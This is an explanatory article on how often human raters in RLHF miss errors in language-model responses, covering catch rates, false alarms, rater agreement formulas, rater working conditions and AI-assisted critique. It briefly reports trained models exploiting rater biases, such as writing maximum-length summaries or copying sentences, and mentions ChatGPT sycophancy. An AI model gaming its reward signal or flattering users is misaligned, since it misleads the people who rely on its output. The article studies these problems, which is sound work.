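# How often human raters miss errors in language model responses, and how assistance changes what they catch

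## Preference labelling and the ways a label can be wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. A company shows a person, called a rater, two or more responses to the same request. The rater picks the best one, and the company trains the model to produce more responses like those picked. Companies also call raters trainers, labellers, annotators or contractors. A rater who overlooks a false date or a bug in a program may pick the response that contains it, and the training data then records the faulty response as the best one.

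Researchers have tried to help raters by showing them search results, a model's written criticism of the response, or arguments for and against it. Whether this help works depends on the measure used, since a rater can notice more mistakes and still pick the wrong response, and training on more accurate picks may not produce a better model.

### From a prompt to a trained model

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* set out the procedure in 2020 for a model that summarised Reddit posts. The same steps apply to a programming question. Suppose the prompt is a user's request for Python code that makes a list of n separate empty lists, to fill in later.

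The company starts with a model that can already answer such requests after a fashion, because it has trained on a great deal of text and on examples of good answers. The model picks each next word partly by chance, so it can give several different responses to one prompt. Say it gives these two:

```python
lists = [[]] * n                  # response A
lists = [[] for _ in range(n)]    # response B
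```

Response A is wrong because it makes one empty list and n references to it. Response B makes a new list each time round the loop. With n set to 3, both print as `[[], [], []]` until the user adds an item. After `lists[0].append(5)`, response B holds `[[5], [], []]`, as the user wanted, while response A holds `[[5], [5], [5]]`.

A rater reads both responses and records which is better. This record is called a preference label. The company collects many thousands of labels on many prompts and uses them to train a second model, called the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Training raises the number for responses that raters chose and lowers it for those they rejected, until the number predicts fairly well which response a rater would prefer.

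In the last stage of training, the language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI ran a million of these rounds, with a penalty that kept the model from drifting too far from its starting point. No rater reads these responses. The reward model scores them in the raters' place, so habits that run through the raters' labels can carry over to them. For instance, OpenAI's raters tended to pick longer summaries, and the trained models ended up writing summaries of the maximum permitted length.

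### Missed errors, false alarms and wrong preferences

A missed error is a real mistake in a response that the rater does not notice. The one in response A is easy to miss. `[0] * n` is common and correct Python, because numbers can't be changed in place, and a rater who knows that idiom may assume `[[]] * n` is also correct. Running the code may not help either, because a rater who prints the result straight away sees n empty lists. Response A is also shorter, so a rater who misses the error picks it. The result is a wrong preference, a label that favours the response that a full and careful check would rank lower.

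A rater can arrive at the same label by misjudging response B, which contains an underscore, a customary name for a loop variable whose value the code never uses. A rater who does not know this may take it for an undefined variable or a leftover placeholder, mark the line as broken, and again prefer response A. This is a false alarm, meaning a correct passage that a rater or an assistant marks as mistaken. A tool that points out more problems can reduce missed errors but add false alarms, so anyone who builds one to help raters has to track both.

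| | Rater accepts response B | Rater raises a false alarm on response B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater notices the bug in response A | Label favours B, correctly | Label depends on which fault looks worse |
| Rater misses the bug in response A | Label depends on length, style or chance | Label favours A, wrongly |

Missed errors and wrong preferences therefore need separate counts. A rater who sees nothing wrong with either response and flips a coin will still choose B half the time. If both responses contain the same bug and are otherwise equally good, the rater can miss it twice without choosing wrongly.

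The catch rate is the share of real mistakes that a rater notices. If a set of responses contains 100 bugs and the rater finds 60, the catch rate is 60%. A high catch rate doesn't by itself show that a rater is accurate, because someone who marked every line as faulty would catch every bug but also flag all the correct lines. Measuring the catch rate also requires knowing where the mistakes are, so researchers often add mistakes to responses on purpose and check whether raters find them. These are called inserted bugs.

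Agreement, or how often two raters give the same label, is easier to measure than accuracy because nobody needs to know the right answer. But raters can agree and be wrong, as when two of them misread `[[]] * n` in the same way. Their mistake may be a systematic error, which favours a particular kind of response, in this case short code that resembles a familiar idiom. A tired rater who clicks the wrong button makes a random error, which is as likely to hurt one kind of response as another.

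Raters can disagree without either making an error. A third response could build the lists in a four-line loop with a comment on each line. A beginner might prefer it to response B and an experienced programmer might find it tedious, but since both versions work, neither has mislabelled anything. OpenAI allowed for this kind of disagreement with summaries, where people trade brevity against coverage depending on what the summary is for. Raters preferred its larger model's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, but this fell to 65% after OpenAI controlled for length, so part of the model's apparent quality reflected a taste for longer summaries.

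It is not always this clear whether a label is wrong. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), raters favoured summaries made of sentences copied whole from the source, and the model learned to copy. OpenAI had asked the raters only to ensure accuracy, and a copied sentence is accurate. The raters followed their instructions, which left out something OpenAI wanted. A label can be wrong only relative to some standard, and for the Python request the user set one with the word "separate".

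An assistant can help a rater by supplying a critique, a text that points out specific problems in a response. Under-reliance is dismissing a correct critique, such as a warning that appending to one list in response A changes them all. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong one, such as a claim that the underscore in response B is a bug. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that people accept even wrong suggestions from a system, and that they agree more readily when they see the suggestion before forming their own view. The paper is about people who supervise AI agents, so the findings may not fully apply to labelling. It also cites studies in which users took a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. An unaided rater can make the same mistake if response A comes with a tidy, confident explanation.

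### Who the raters are and how they work

Most raters are contractors, and AI companies usually hire them through intermediaries such as Scale AI, Mercor, Telus and GlobalLogic. Nobody has a firm count, but The Nation (2025) carried an organiser's estimate that Google alone may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026).

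Two surveys describe American data workers rather differently. In Oxford Economics' *Impact of Data Annotation* (2025), 84% of respondents held at least a bachelor's degree and 94% had other professional or academic activities. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, 160 workers surveyed between April and July 2025 reported a median wage of $15 an hour, and a quarter of them relied on public assistance. The sponsors of both surveys had a stake in the results. Scale AI commissioned the first, while a union and an advocacy group produced the second. The union recruited its respondents through social media and worker networks. Both surveys cover data work in general, not only preference labelling.

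Pay varies widely. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, a job board, showed a median advertised rate of $50 an hour on December 5, 2026, with most offers between $35 and $150. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the same site, showed that the best-paying platform typically advertised more than four times the rate of the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. Advertised rates don't account for unpaid waiting time. Two thirds of the workers in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks to appear, and only 30% said they were paid for time without tasks.

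Time per task affects how many errors raters miss more than pay does. The Mercor workers whom 凤凰网 described spent several hours on each task, writing model answers and the criteria for judging them, but other raters have very little time. One Google rater saw the timer for each task fall from 30 minutes to 15, according to the Guardian report that Casilli (2025) reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. In those 15 minutes the rater had to read, fact-check and rate a response of about 500 words. In the union survey, more than half of the workers who had target times said the targets were often too short to do the task accurately. A former worker for the platform Outlier described tasks that allowed five minutes to read, grade and comment on something as long as an essay. On some projects, a task that ran past its limit expired and the worker was not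 paid for it.

Nobody in these accounts measured how many errors raters missed. But appending an element to response A and checking the other lists is an extra step that a rater has to think of and have time for, and a rater on a five-minute timer has good reason to skip it.

Expertise is the other constraint. Only 13% of the workers whom AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed said they never received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised material they could not judge, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. Under a policy like that, a rater who knows no Python could grade the prose around `[[]] * n` without checking the code.

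Companies do check raters' work. Telus scores its raters weekly on quality-control tasks, and a GlobalLogic worker in Texas reported having to reach 97% accuracy with guidance documents that did not cover much of what came up. Other raters do some of the checking. Mercor's *Data Annotator* (2026), an advertisement for a job paying $40 to $45 an hour, lists auditing other annotators' work among the duties. Auditors can miss errors too. The former Outlier worker, a business specialist, described being marked down by a reviewer without that background and then having to appeal. Similarly, a reviewer who believes `[[]] * n` is fine will mark down the rater who caught the bug.

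### Raters who break the rules

The discussion so far assumes that raters are trying to do the work themselves. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by 404 Media in September 2026, describes accounts of raters handing the work to AI. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents. Two of the three said that employers had dismissed people for using AI in their work. One said it happened "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Another admitted to using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which had employed two of the three, told Cox that its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes anyone it confirms has done it. OpenAI declined to comment, according to a Slashdot post with the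 same title (2026).

The contractors who review this work are also not allowed to use AI or AI-detection software. They look for repeated words, tell-tale punctuation and suspiciously quick completion. Workers who use AI carefully are presumably less likely to be caught this way.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, described choosing outputs at random without paying attention, or deliberately choosing the worst one. Cox does not link this contractor to OpenAI. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating the same kind of material.

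These few anonymous testimonies can't establish a rate, because "tons" has no denominator and nobody can count the people who were never caught. They do show that a bad label can come from random answering, sabotage or covert use of AI. Suppose, for illustration, that conscientious raters label 80 of 100 pairs correctly. If coin flips replace ten of the 100 labels, the expected number of correct ones falls to 77. If a saboteur with the same skill inverts ten, it falls to 74. The effect of covert AI use is harder to quantify, since it might raise or lower accuracy. It mixes a model's judgement, including its blind spots, into data that the company believes to be human. It also blurs the line between unaided raters and assisted ones, who see a model's output about the response by design.

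### Where people still give the feedback

Programming now needs human labels less than most work does. A computer can check whether code compiles and prints the right output, so a model can improve by trial and error without a rater. Few other activities offer such a clear signal, according to 凤凰网, and no objective test can determine whether a financial analysis or advertising copy is good. So AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed criteria for good work in their fields, which software can then apply to any number of responses.

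People still judge conversation directly. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations and rating and critiquing the replies, partly to make the chatbot less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter users and agree with them). Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models. This work also involves matters of fact. An Outlier rater who spoke to Nieman Lab scored real, anonymised chats that often turned to literature, mathematics and health.

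Some ratings are used to evaluate a system rather than to train a reward model. According to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, Google says its raters' feedback helps it measure how well its systems work but does "not directly impact" its algorithms or models. A missed error in this feedback distorts the company's estimate of how good its product is, which is a separate problem from training on a wrong preference.

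Automatic tests and written criteria can also miss errors. In Python, `[[]] * 3 == [[], [], []]` is true, so a test that only compares response A with the expected output will pass it. Response A also meets the criterion "n empty lists". To fail response A, a test has to check that the lists are separate, for instance by changing one and inspecting the others, or by evaluating `lists[0] is lists[1]`. A rater who overlooks the bug affects only one comparison, but if the person writing the test overlooks it, the test will pass the bug in every response it grades.

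## How rater error is estimated

A company with a hundred thousand preference labels has no set of correct answers to check them against. To estimate how many labels are wrong, it can work out the correct answers for a small sample, plant mistakes in responses and see whether raters catch them, or compare raters with one another.

### Items with known answers

The most direct way to estimate a rater's error rate is to mix items with known answers into their ordinary work and count the mistakes. Researchers can also use the result to correct error counts elsewhere. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of wrong labels in image datasets, did this with one annotator, who judged whether each image's existing label was right. On 29 control images, the annotator never called a correct label wrong but accepted 29% of the wrong labels.

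Suppose the same person marks 20% of a new batch as wrong. That figure combines the wrong labels the annotator caught with any false alarms:

`observed share = true share × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate`

Solving for the true share gives

`true share = (observed share − false-alarm rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate)`

which is 0.20 / 0.71, or 28%. The weak point is the sample. Only 14 of the control images had wrong labels, so "29%" means four images, and the annotator's real miss rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 12% to 55%. Across that range, the true share in the new batch runs from 23% to 44%.

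The known items also have to test the right skill. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) included responses that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored these below the genuine response more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But raters recruited in the same way reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found by careful checking. Programming allows a closer test. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paired a solution that passed a set of automatic tests with one that failed, and asked OpenAI's contractors which was correct. Every mistake on such a pair is a wrong preference, but these pairs exist only where software can check which answer is correct.

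People look less hard for things they rarely find. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, and the students knew it, they missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells. They missed a smaller share when half were cancerous. If the same holds for text, a test set in which half the responses have bugs will overstate the share of bugs that raters catch in ordinary work.

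Known items can change the behaviour they are meant to measure. In a second experiment, on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues raised the share of cancerous cells from 20% to 50% among the images on which raters received feedback. Raters then missed fewer cancerous cells among the other images, where the share stayed at 20%.

### Experts and second reviewers

Without an answer key, researchers can ask someone better qualified to rate a sample again. Hosking and colleagues annotated 300 examples for each type of error themselves, and called the result a useful but not strictly unbiased estimate of the true error rates. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had three raters specially trained in fact-checking judge each of 1,918 sentences, and took the majority's answer as correct.

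Experts make mistakes too. Walter and Irwig, reviewing the same problem in medicine, noted that it is tempting to treat one source, such as a senior clinician, as free of error. Torrance (1994) pointed out that this will generally overstate the juniors' error rates. Suppose an expert is right 95% of the time and a rater 80% on a two-way choice, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 77% of items, 76% where both are right and 1% where both are wrong, so the rater appears to be right 77% of the time instead of 80%. But if the two are prone to the same mistakes, the rater's error rate is understated, because an error that both miss is counted as a correct rating.

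Having a second contractor check ratings is cheaper than hiring an outside expert. In OpenAI's critique project, a more experienced contractor reviewed a median of 14% of each contractor's tasks. McAleese and colleagues also had contractors recheck ChatGPT responses that a first rater had called "flawless". When a model had flagged a problem and the contractors could read its critique, they found a problem that substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Second raters without critiques gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of responses. The 24% covers only responses the model had flagged, so the gap doesn't by itself show how many problems the unaided raters missed.

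Two independent reviews allow a rough estimate of how many bugs both reviewers missed. If the first reviewer finds 60 bugs, the second finds 50, and 30 are on both lists, then the second found half of the first one's bugs. If the second reviewer also found half of all the bugs, there are about 100 in total. The two lists cover 80 of them, so both reviewers missed about 20. This estimate is probably too low, because the bugs on the first list tend to be the easy ones, which the second reviewer is more likely to find than the rest.

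### Inserted bugs and bugs that people found

McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written code and describe each one as if they had caught it in a code review. The faulty line in response A is an example from their paper. Contractors also ran a critic model on the altered code and were supposed to keep a bug only if the model missed it at least once in three tries. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

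Inserting a bug lets researchers ask a specific question, whether a critique mentions that bug, instead of a vague one about quality. Contractors agreed more often on this question than on whether a critique was comprehensive or contained a nitpick.

The drawback is that people invented the bugs, which may not resemble the mistakes a model makes. A kind of mistake that nobody thinks to insert will be missing from the test. McAleese and colleagues trained their critic model mostly on inserted bugs, and it learned not to mention many types of error that were rarer among them. The inserted bugs were also harder to notice and more severe, on average, than those in the team's second test set. Catch rates on inserted bugs, such as several in the section on code and reasoning, may therefore be lower than the rates on everyday bugs.

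The second test set consisted of responses that a rater had scored low during ordinary labelling, citing a clear problem. These bugs are natural, because a model produced them, but a rater has noticed every one. To see how much this matters, suppose there are 100 natural bugs, 60 easy and 40 hard, and raters catch 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones.

| | Easy bugs | Hard bugs | Total |
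|---|---|---|---|
| In the responses | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Caught by the first rater, so in the test set | 54 | 8 | 62 |
| Caught again by a second, equally good rater | 48.6 | 1.6 | 50.2 |

The second rater seems to catch 81% of bugs (50.2 out of 62), but the true rate is 62%. The estimate is too high because the test leaves out the 38 bugs that the first rater missed, 32 of which are hard.

### Inferring reliability from overlapping labels

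When several raters judge the same items, their answers can help estimate how reliable each rater is, even if nobody knows the correct answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for doing this with patient records, where doctors' accounts of the same patient may differ. The method is still in use. It estimates the correct answers by giving more weight to reliable raters, and estimates each rater's reliability by comparing their answers with those estimates. Because each estimate depends on the other, the algorithm alternates between them until they stop changing appreciably.

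For the question "does this response contain a bug?", it runs as follows:

1. Guess two rates for each rater: the share of buggy responses that the rater flags, and the share of clean responses that the rater passes. The version in *SkillAggregation* (2024) starts with random values between 0.5 and 1. Guess, too, what share of all responses have bugs.
2. For each response, work out the probability of a bug. Take the overall share of buggy responses and multiply it by the chance that each rater would have answered as they did if there were a bug. Do the same for a clean response. Divide the first product by the sum of the two.
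3. Use these probabilities to re-estimate the raters' rates. If four responses have bug probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, they count as 2.0 buggy responses. A rater who flagged the first two gets a catch rate of 1.7 / 2.0, or 85%. The new overall share of buggy responses is the average probability, here 50%.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.
5. Label a response as buggy if its final probability is above one half.

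*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example of step 2 in which the estimated label differs from the majority vote. In the example, 20% of responses have a bug. Rater 1 flags 75% of buggy responses and 40% of clean ones, rater 2 flags 65% and 30%, and rater 3 flags 90% and 20%. When raters 1 and 2 flag a response and rater 3 passes it, the estimated label is clean.

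```
bug:     0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975
no bug:  0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768
```

The probability of a bug is 0.00975 / 0.08655, or about 11%. Two raters who often raise false alarms count for less than one who rarely misses a bug.

The method also handles some of the rule-breaking described earlier. Random answers are equally likely whether or not there is a bug, so they cancel out of the calculation. A saboteur who always gives the wrong answer is as informative as a rater who always gives the right one, once the algorithm identifies which is which, but it can't do this if too many raters are saboteurs.

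In simulations for *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), Dawid and Skene's method recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote. The advantage grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when annotators missed more than they falsely flagged, as is to be expected with subtle bugs. The simulated votes were independent, but real votes may not be. *SURF* (2020) explains that the method assumes raters err independently and that their chance of error depends on the true label, not on the particular item. A bug like `[[]] * n` breaks that assumption because it is harder to spot than most. If four out of five raters miss it, the algorithm will probably label the code clean and rate the fifth rater as prone to false alarms.

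The method also needs enough raters to judge the same items. With two raters and a yes-or-no question, the data give three independent proportions, but there are five unknowns: two error rates for each rater and the overall share of bugs. Adding a third rater raises both numbers to seven.

### What agreement implies about accuracy

Two raters are enough if one is willing to assume more. Suppose each picks the better of two responses with the same probability p, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right, which has probability p², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)²:

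`agreement = p² + (1 − p)²`

Turned round, this is

`p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2`

Under this formula, 73% agreement implies that each rater is right about 84% of the time, and 63% agreement implies about 76%. At 73% agreement, both raters are right on about 70% of pairs and both wrong on about 3%. The formula assumes that raters do better than chance, because two raters who were each wrong 84% of the time would also agree on 73% of pairs.

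OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the raters who produced its training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which implies an accuracy of 84%. A second group, hired without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, which implies 87%. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the screening favoured raters who agreed with OpenAI's researchers. Skipping the test is unlikely to have made raters more accurate, so the gap is a reason to be wary of converting agreement into accuracy.

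Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports about 63% agreement between raters and the company's researchers, which the company called poor. Anthropic had not filtered its raters by agreement. There is little reason to assume that the raters and researchers were equally accurate. If the raters' accuracy is p and the researchers' is q, the formula for agreement becomes pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). If the researchers were right 90% of the time, the raters were right about 66% of the time. If the researchers were always right, the raters were right about 63% of the time. Assuming equal accuracy gives 76%, which is the highest estimate for the raters, provided that the researchers were at least as accurate as they were.

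Those figures come from early chatbots. In *TaP* (2025), people comparing pairs of responses to 300 prompts agreed nearly 80% of the time, above the 60% to 75% in earlier work. If they had been given only two choices, 80% agreement would imply 89% accuracy, but they could also declare a tie, so the formula doesn't quite fit. The language models that judged the same pairs agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, which could mean that they were more accurate or that similar models make similar mistakes.

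### When raters share a blind spot

Of the formula's assumptions, independence causes the largest errors when it is false. Suppose a fifth of all pairs contain a bug that every rater misses, as response A might, so they all pick the wrong response. On the rest, raters are right 90% of the time and err independently. They will agree on 86% of all pairs, and the formula will give an accuracy of 92%, although they are right on only 72%.

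Real raters tend to miss the same errors. Anthropic did not expect its raters to do much fact-checking, and the raters often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. Hosking and colleagues found that raters were less likely to notice factual errors in confident text. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a project in which annotators marking names in text tended to miss the same hard-to-identify ones.

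Individual raters in Jain and colleagues' data were right 75.1% of the time. If their errors were independent, the majority of five such raters would be right about 90% of the time. The actual majority, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right on only 80.6% of sentences. Either raters tended to be wrong about the same sentences, or some of the reference labels were wrong. A majority vote can also do worse than individual raters. When Epping and colleagues' students individually missed more than half the cancerous cells, a majority vote missed even more.

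Assistance from a model can cause raters to make errors they would not make alone. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes two items that three unassisted raters all got right and three assisted raters all got wrong. In one, the assistance criticised the better reply's closing questions about a movie as out of place, and all three assisted raters chose the other reply. Because the assisted raters agreed with each other on both items, measuring their agreement would not have revealed the errors. The two examples were hand-picked, so they can't show how often this happens.

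High agreement can also hide rare errors. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators judged a set of 200 test pairs. One accepted all of them and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was zero, because someone who accepts everything will agree this often with someone who accepts 99.5% of items at random. Similarly, if five responses in 100 have bugs, two raters who never flag anything agree completely but miss all five.

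### When raters disagree about taste

Differences in taste have the opposite effect and make the formula underestimate accuracy. Suppose half of all pairs have a better response, which each rater identifies 95% of the time, and the other half are matters of taste on which raters split evenly. Two raters then agree about 70% of the time, and the formula gives an accuracy of 82%, although raters are 95% accurate on the pairs that have a better response.

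*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. Raters disagreed about which was better on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these disagreements to identify the causes, and often found more than one. Length played a part in 38% of disagreements in the first dataset and 44% in the second, and errors in a response played a part in 14% and 24%. This is good evidence that most disagreement isn't error, but it is little help in estimating how common errors are, because a mistake that every rater overlooks causes no disagreement.

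Agreement also depends on what raters are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters who gave one overall preference agreed 61.65% of the time. When they were asked separately about helpfulness and safety, they agreed 69.00% and 66.53% of the time, respectively. Some of the disagreement over overall preference was presumably about how to weigh helpfulness against safety. Some questions have no right answer even in principle. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people agreed only 56.0% of the time on which of two arguments was more persuasive. The formula converts this to an accuracy of 67%, but it is unclear what would count as a correct answer.

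Raters are also inconsistent with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their choices after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Where they had at first found one response only slightly better, the figure was 58.6%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Neither stable tastes nor stable false beliefs can explain the changes, since both would produce the same choice each time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some raters have no preference until they are asked for one. If so, some of the noise in labels may not come from mistakes.

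Raters can agree less about factual errors than about other features of the same response, even though factual questions have right answers. On a chance-adjusted scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Hosking and colleagues' raters scored 0.94 on whether a response had refused the request and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. Raters can spot a refusal by reading the response, but they have to look up claims to find a false one, and some may not have done so.

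## How often unaided raters miss factual errors

The number of false claims a rater misses depends largely on how much text the rater has to check. People who judged one sentence at a time and could use a search engine were right about three quarters of the time, while people who checked long medical answers each missed about four in five errors.

### One sentence at a time

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave raters fairly favourable conditions. The 1,918 sentences came from responses that Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. In the first round, 475 people from the crowdwork platform Prolific rated the sentences without help from a model. The researchers had screened them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. Each rater took a short tutorial, passed a quiz and then judged one sentence at a time, with the rest of the response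 shown for context. Raters could search the web and were instructed to put quality ahead of quantity. They averaged about 25 sentences an hour.

Individual ratings matched the reference label 75.1% of the time. The other 24.9% included missed errors, false alarms, and answers of "can't confidently assess", which the researchers counted as wrong. If three quarters of the sentences were true, a rater could score 75% without catching any errors by approving every sentence.

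Some sentences were harder to rate than others. In a second round, unaided raters checked 280 sentences on which Jain and colleagues' fact-checking model had low confidence, and only 67.3% of their ratings were correct.

The researchers offered another group a bonus equal to their hourly rate for getting at least 80% right, but it made little difference. This group scored 68.9% on the 280 sentences, too small an improvement to rule out chance. On the sentences that the model had judged wrongly, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, which was barely statistically significant.

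Practice seems to have helped more. By the third round, many raters had experience with this task and similar ones. Unaided individual accuracy was then 82.7% on the full set and 74.1% on the 280 hard sentences. But the researchers did not assign people to practise or not, so some of the improvement may have come from weaker raters dropping out. (Other groups in the later rounds saw a model's search results or verdicts, and these figures leave them out.)

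### Why a majority vote helps less than it should

A company that doesn't trust individual raters can ask five of them and take the majority. If each is right with probability p and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

`p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²`

At p = 0.75 this comes to 0.237 + 0.396 + 0.264, or about 0.90, the 90% quoted earlier for Jain and colleagues' raters. The raters' actual majority vote was right on 80.6% of sentences, or 84.7% according to an appendix to the paper.

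The calculation is too optimistic because it uses the same 75% chance of a correct rating for every sentence. Either of two hypothetical situations could produce a result like the measured one. In the first, a fifth of the sentences touch on a common misconception, so most raters misjudge them. In the second, no sentence involves a misconception, but two fifths are so obscure that raters can only guess.

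| | Share of sentences | Each rater is right | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions: ordinary sentences | 80% | 87.5% | 98.4% |
| Misconceptions: misleading sentences | 20% | 25% | 10.4% |
| Misconceptions: all sentences | 100% | 75% | 80.8% |
| Guesswork: ordinary sentences | 60% | 92% | 99.5% |
| Guesswork: obscure sentences | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Guesswork: all sentences | 100% | 75.2% | 79.7% |

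Both examples come within a point of the measured figures, and hiring more raters wouldn't help in either. Even a thousand would be right on only about 80% of sentences. Raters usually split three to two on an obscure sentence, so the company can see that it needs an expert, but they mostly agree on a misleading one, which gives the company no reason to check it again.

Voting can also discard errors that a rater caught. Suppose each of five raters independently has a 20% chance of noticing a particular error. At least three will notice it only 6% of the time, so a majority vote will nearly always miss it. But at least one will notice it 67% of the time. For errors like this, it makes more sense to collect everything that any rater flags and have someone check it. This also produces more false alarms. If each rater wrongly flags 3% of true sentences, at least one of the five will flag 14%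 of them.

### Errors in long responses

A 20% chance is realistic for long answers. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected 541 chatbot responses to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Their 20 annotators were AI researchers, students training for medical professions, and medical experts. Each annotator first judged a response as a whole, then went through it one section at a time, usually a paragraph or list item.

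General practitioners and, separately, fact-checkers who had passed Prolific's skills assessments then ruled on 834 sections where there was some sign of an error. The annotators had disagreed about half of these, and in most of the rest only GPT-5 had reported a problem. The average annotator had flagged 21% of the sections that the doctors considered wrong and 20% of those that the fact-checkers did. False alarms were much less of a problem, since the doctors agreed with 87% of the annotators' flags and the fact-checkers with 75%.

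The medical experts caught the fewest errors. By the doctors' rulings, they caught 12%, compared with 22% for the students and 37% for the AI researchers. Cecil and Freedman suggest that the experts relied more on what they already knew, since the other two groups had to find at least one source for each response and the experts did not. The groups also saw different sets of responses, so the gap may not be due to expertise.

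The 20% figure may be too low. The instructions told annotators that they didn't need to verify citations, but the doctors could count a nonexistent publication as a minor error. The doctors also saw comments from the annotators and GPT-5. Doctors who had found no error, or who wanted to do more research, then had to reconsider on the assumption that the comments were correct. Doctors reported an error in 65% of their judgements before reconsidering and in another 20% afterward, so about a quarter of the errors they reported depended on these comments. When two doctors judged the same section, they disagreed 19% of the time.

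The 20% figure may also be too high, because doctors never reviewed most of the errors that neither the annotators nor GPT-5 noticed, so those errors don't count as missed.

Some of the missed errors mattered. In 35% of their initial judgements, the doctors said that a section contained false information that would hinder the patient's actions or understanding. The researchers produced 140 of the responses by instructing a model to include an error, so the dataset can't show how often chatbots make such mistakes unprompted.

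Cecil and Freedman then tried the same method on MedExpert, an existing dataset of chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Doctors reviewed 65 sections that GPT-5 had flagged but the original annotators had passed, and found errors in 51. The original annotators were looking for claims that might harm patients, so some of these errors were arguably outside their remit, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis. Others were within it, including a claim about how much vaginal bleeding is normal after the procedure.

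Text on general subjects gave a similar result in 2023. Hosking and colleagues drew up a list of ten faults that almost any response should avoid:

- harmful or offensive content
- bad grammar or spelling
- acting outside a chatbot's role, for instance by offering to make a phone call
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- ignoring instructions about format or length
- irrelevance
- factual errors
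- inconsistency with the request, such as misreporting an article that the user asked the model to summarise
- self-contradiction

In one experiment by Hosking and colleagues, raters read whole responses to prompts for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and answered yes or no for each possible fault. Excluding refusals, raters reported factual errors in 4.3% of ordinary responses, while the researchers found them in 20.3% of the sample they checked. Even if every error the raters reported was real, they caught only about a fifth of the errors.

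Part of this shortfall may come from how the researchers combined the ratings. They collected four ratings per response and took the most common answer, counting a tie as half an error. If each rater independently caught 30% of errors, only about 22% would count as caught under this method. So individual raters may have done somewhat better than the combined figure.

They also worked fast. They earned £0.60 for each pair of responses, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. A rater had to read the prompt and both responses and check each response for seven faults, which left little time to check facts on Wikipedia or Google as instructed.

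Lack of searching can't be the whole explanation, though, because raters also missed errors that they could have found by comparing the response with the prompt. They reported inconsistency with the request in 5.0% of ordinary responses, while the researchers found it in 15.2%. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) describes a related problem in DeFacto, an older dataset in which people explained what was wrong with summaries. They often left out errors, even though the source text was available. The 2025 paper's researchers had a language model suggest further errors and then reviewed the suggestions themselves. Their study looked for individual errors in a text and didn't ask for a judgment of the whole.

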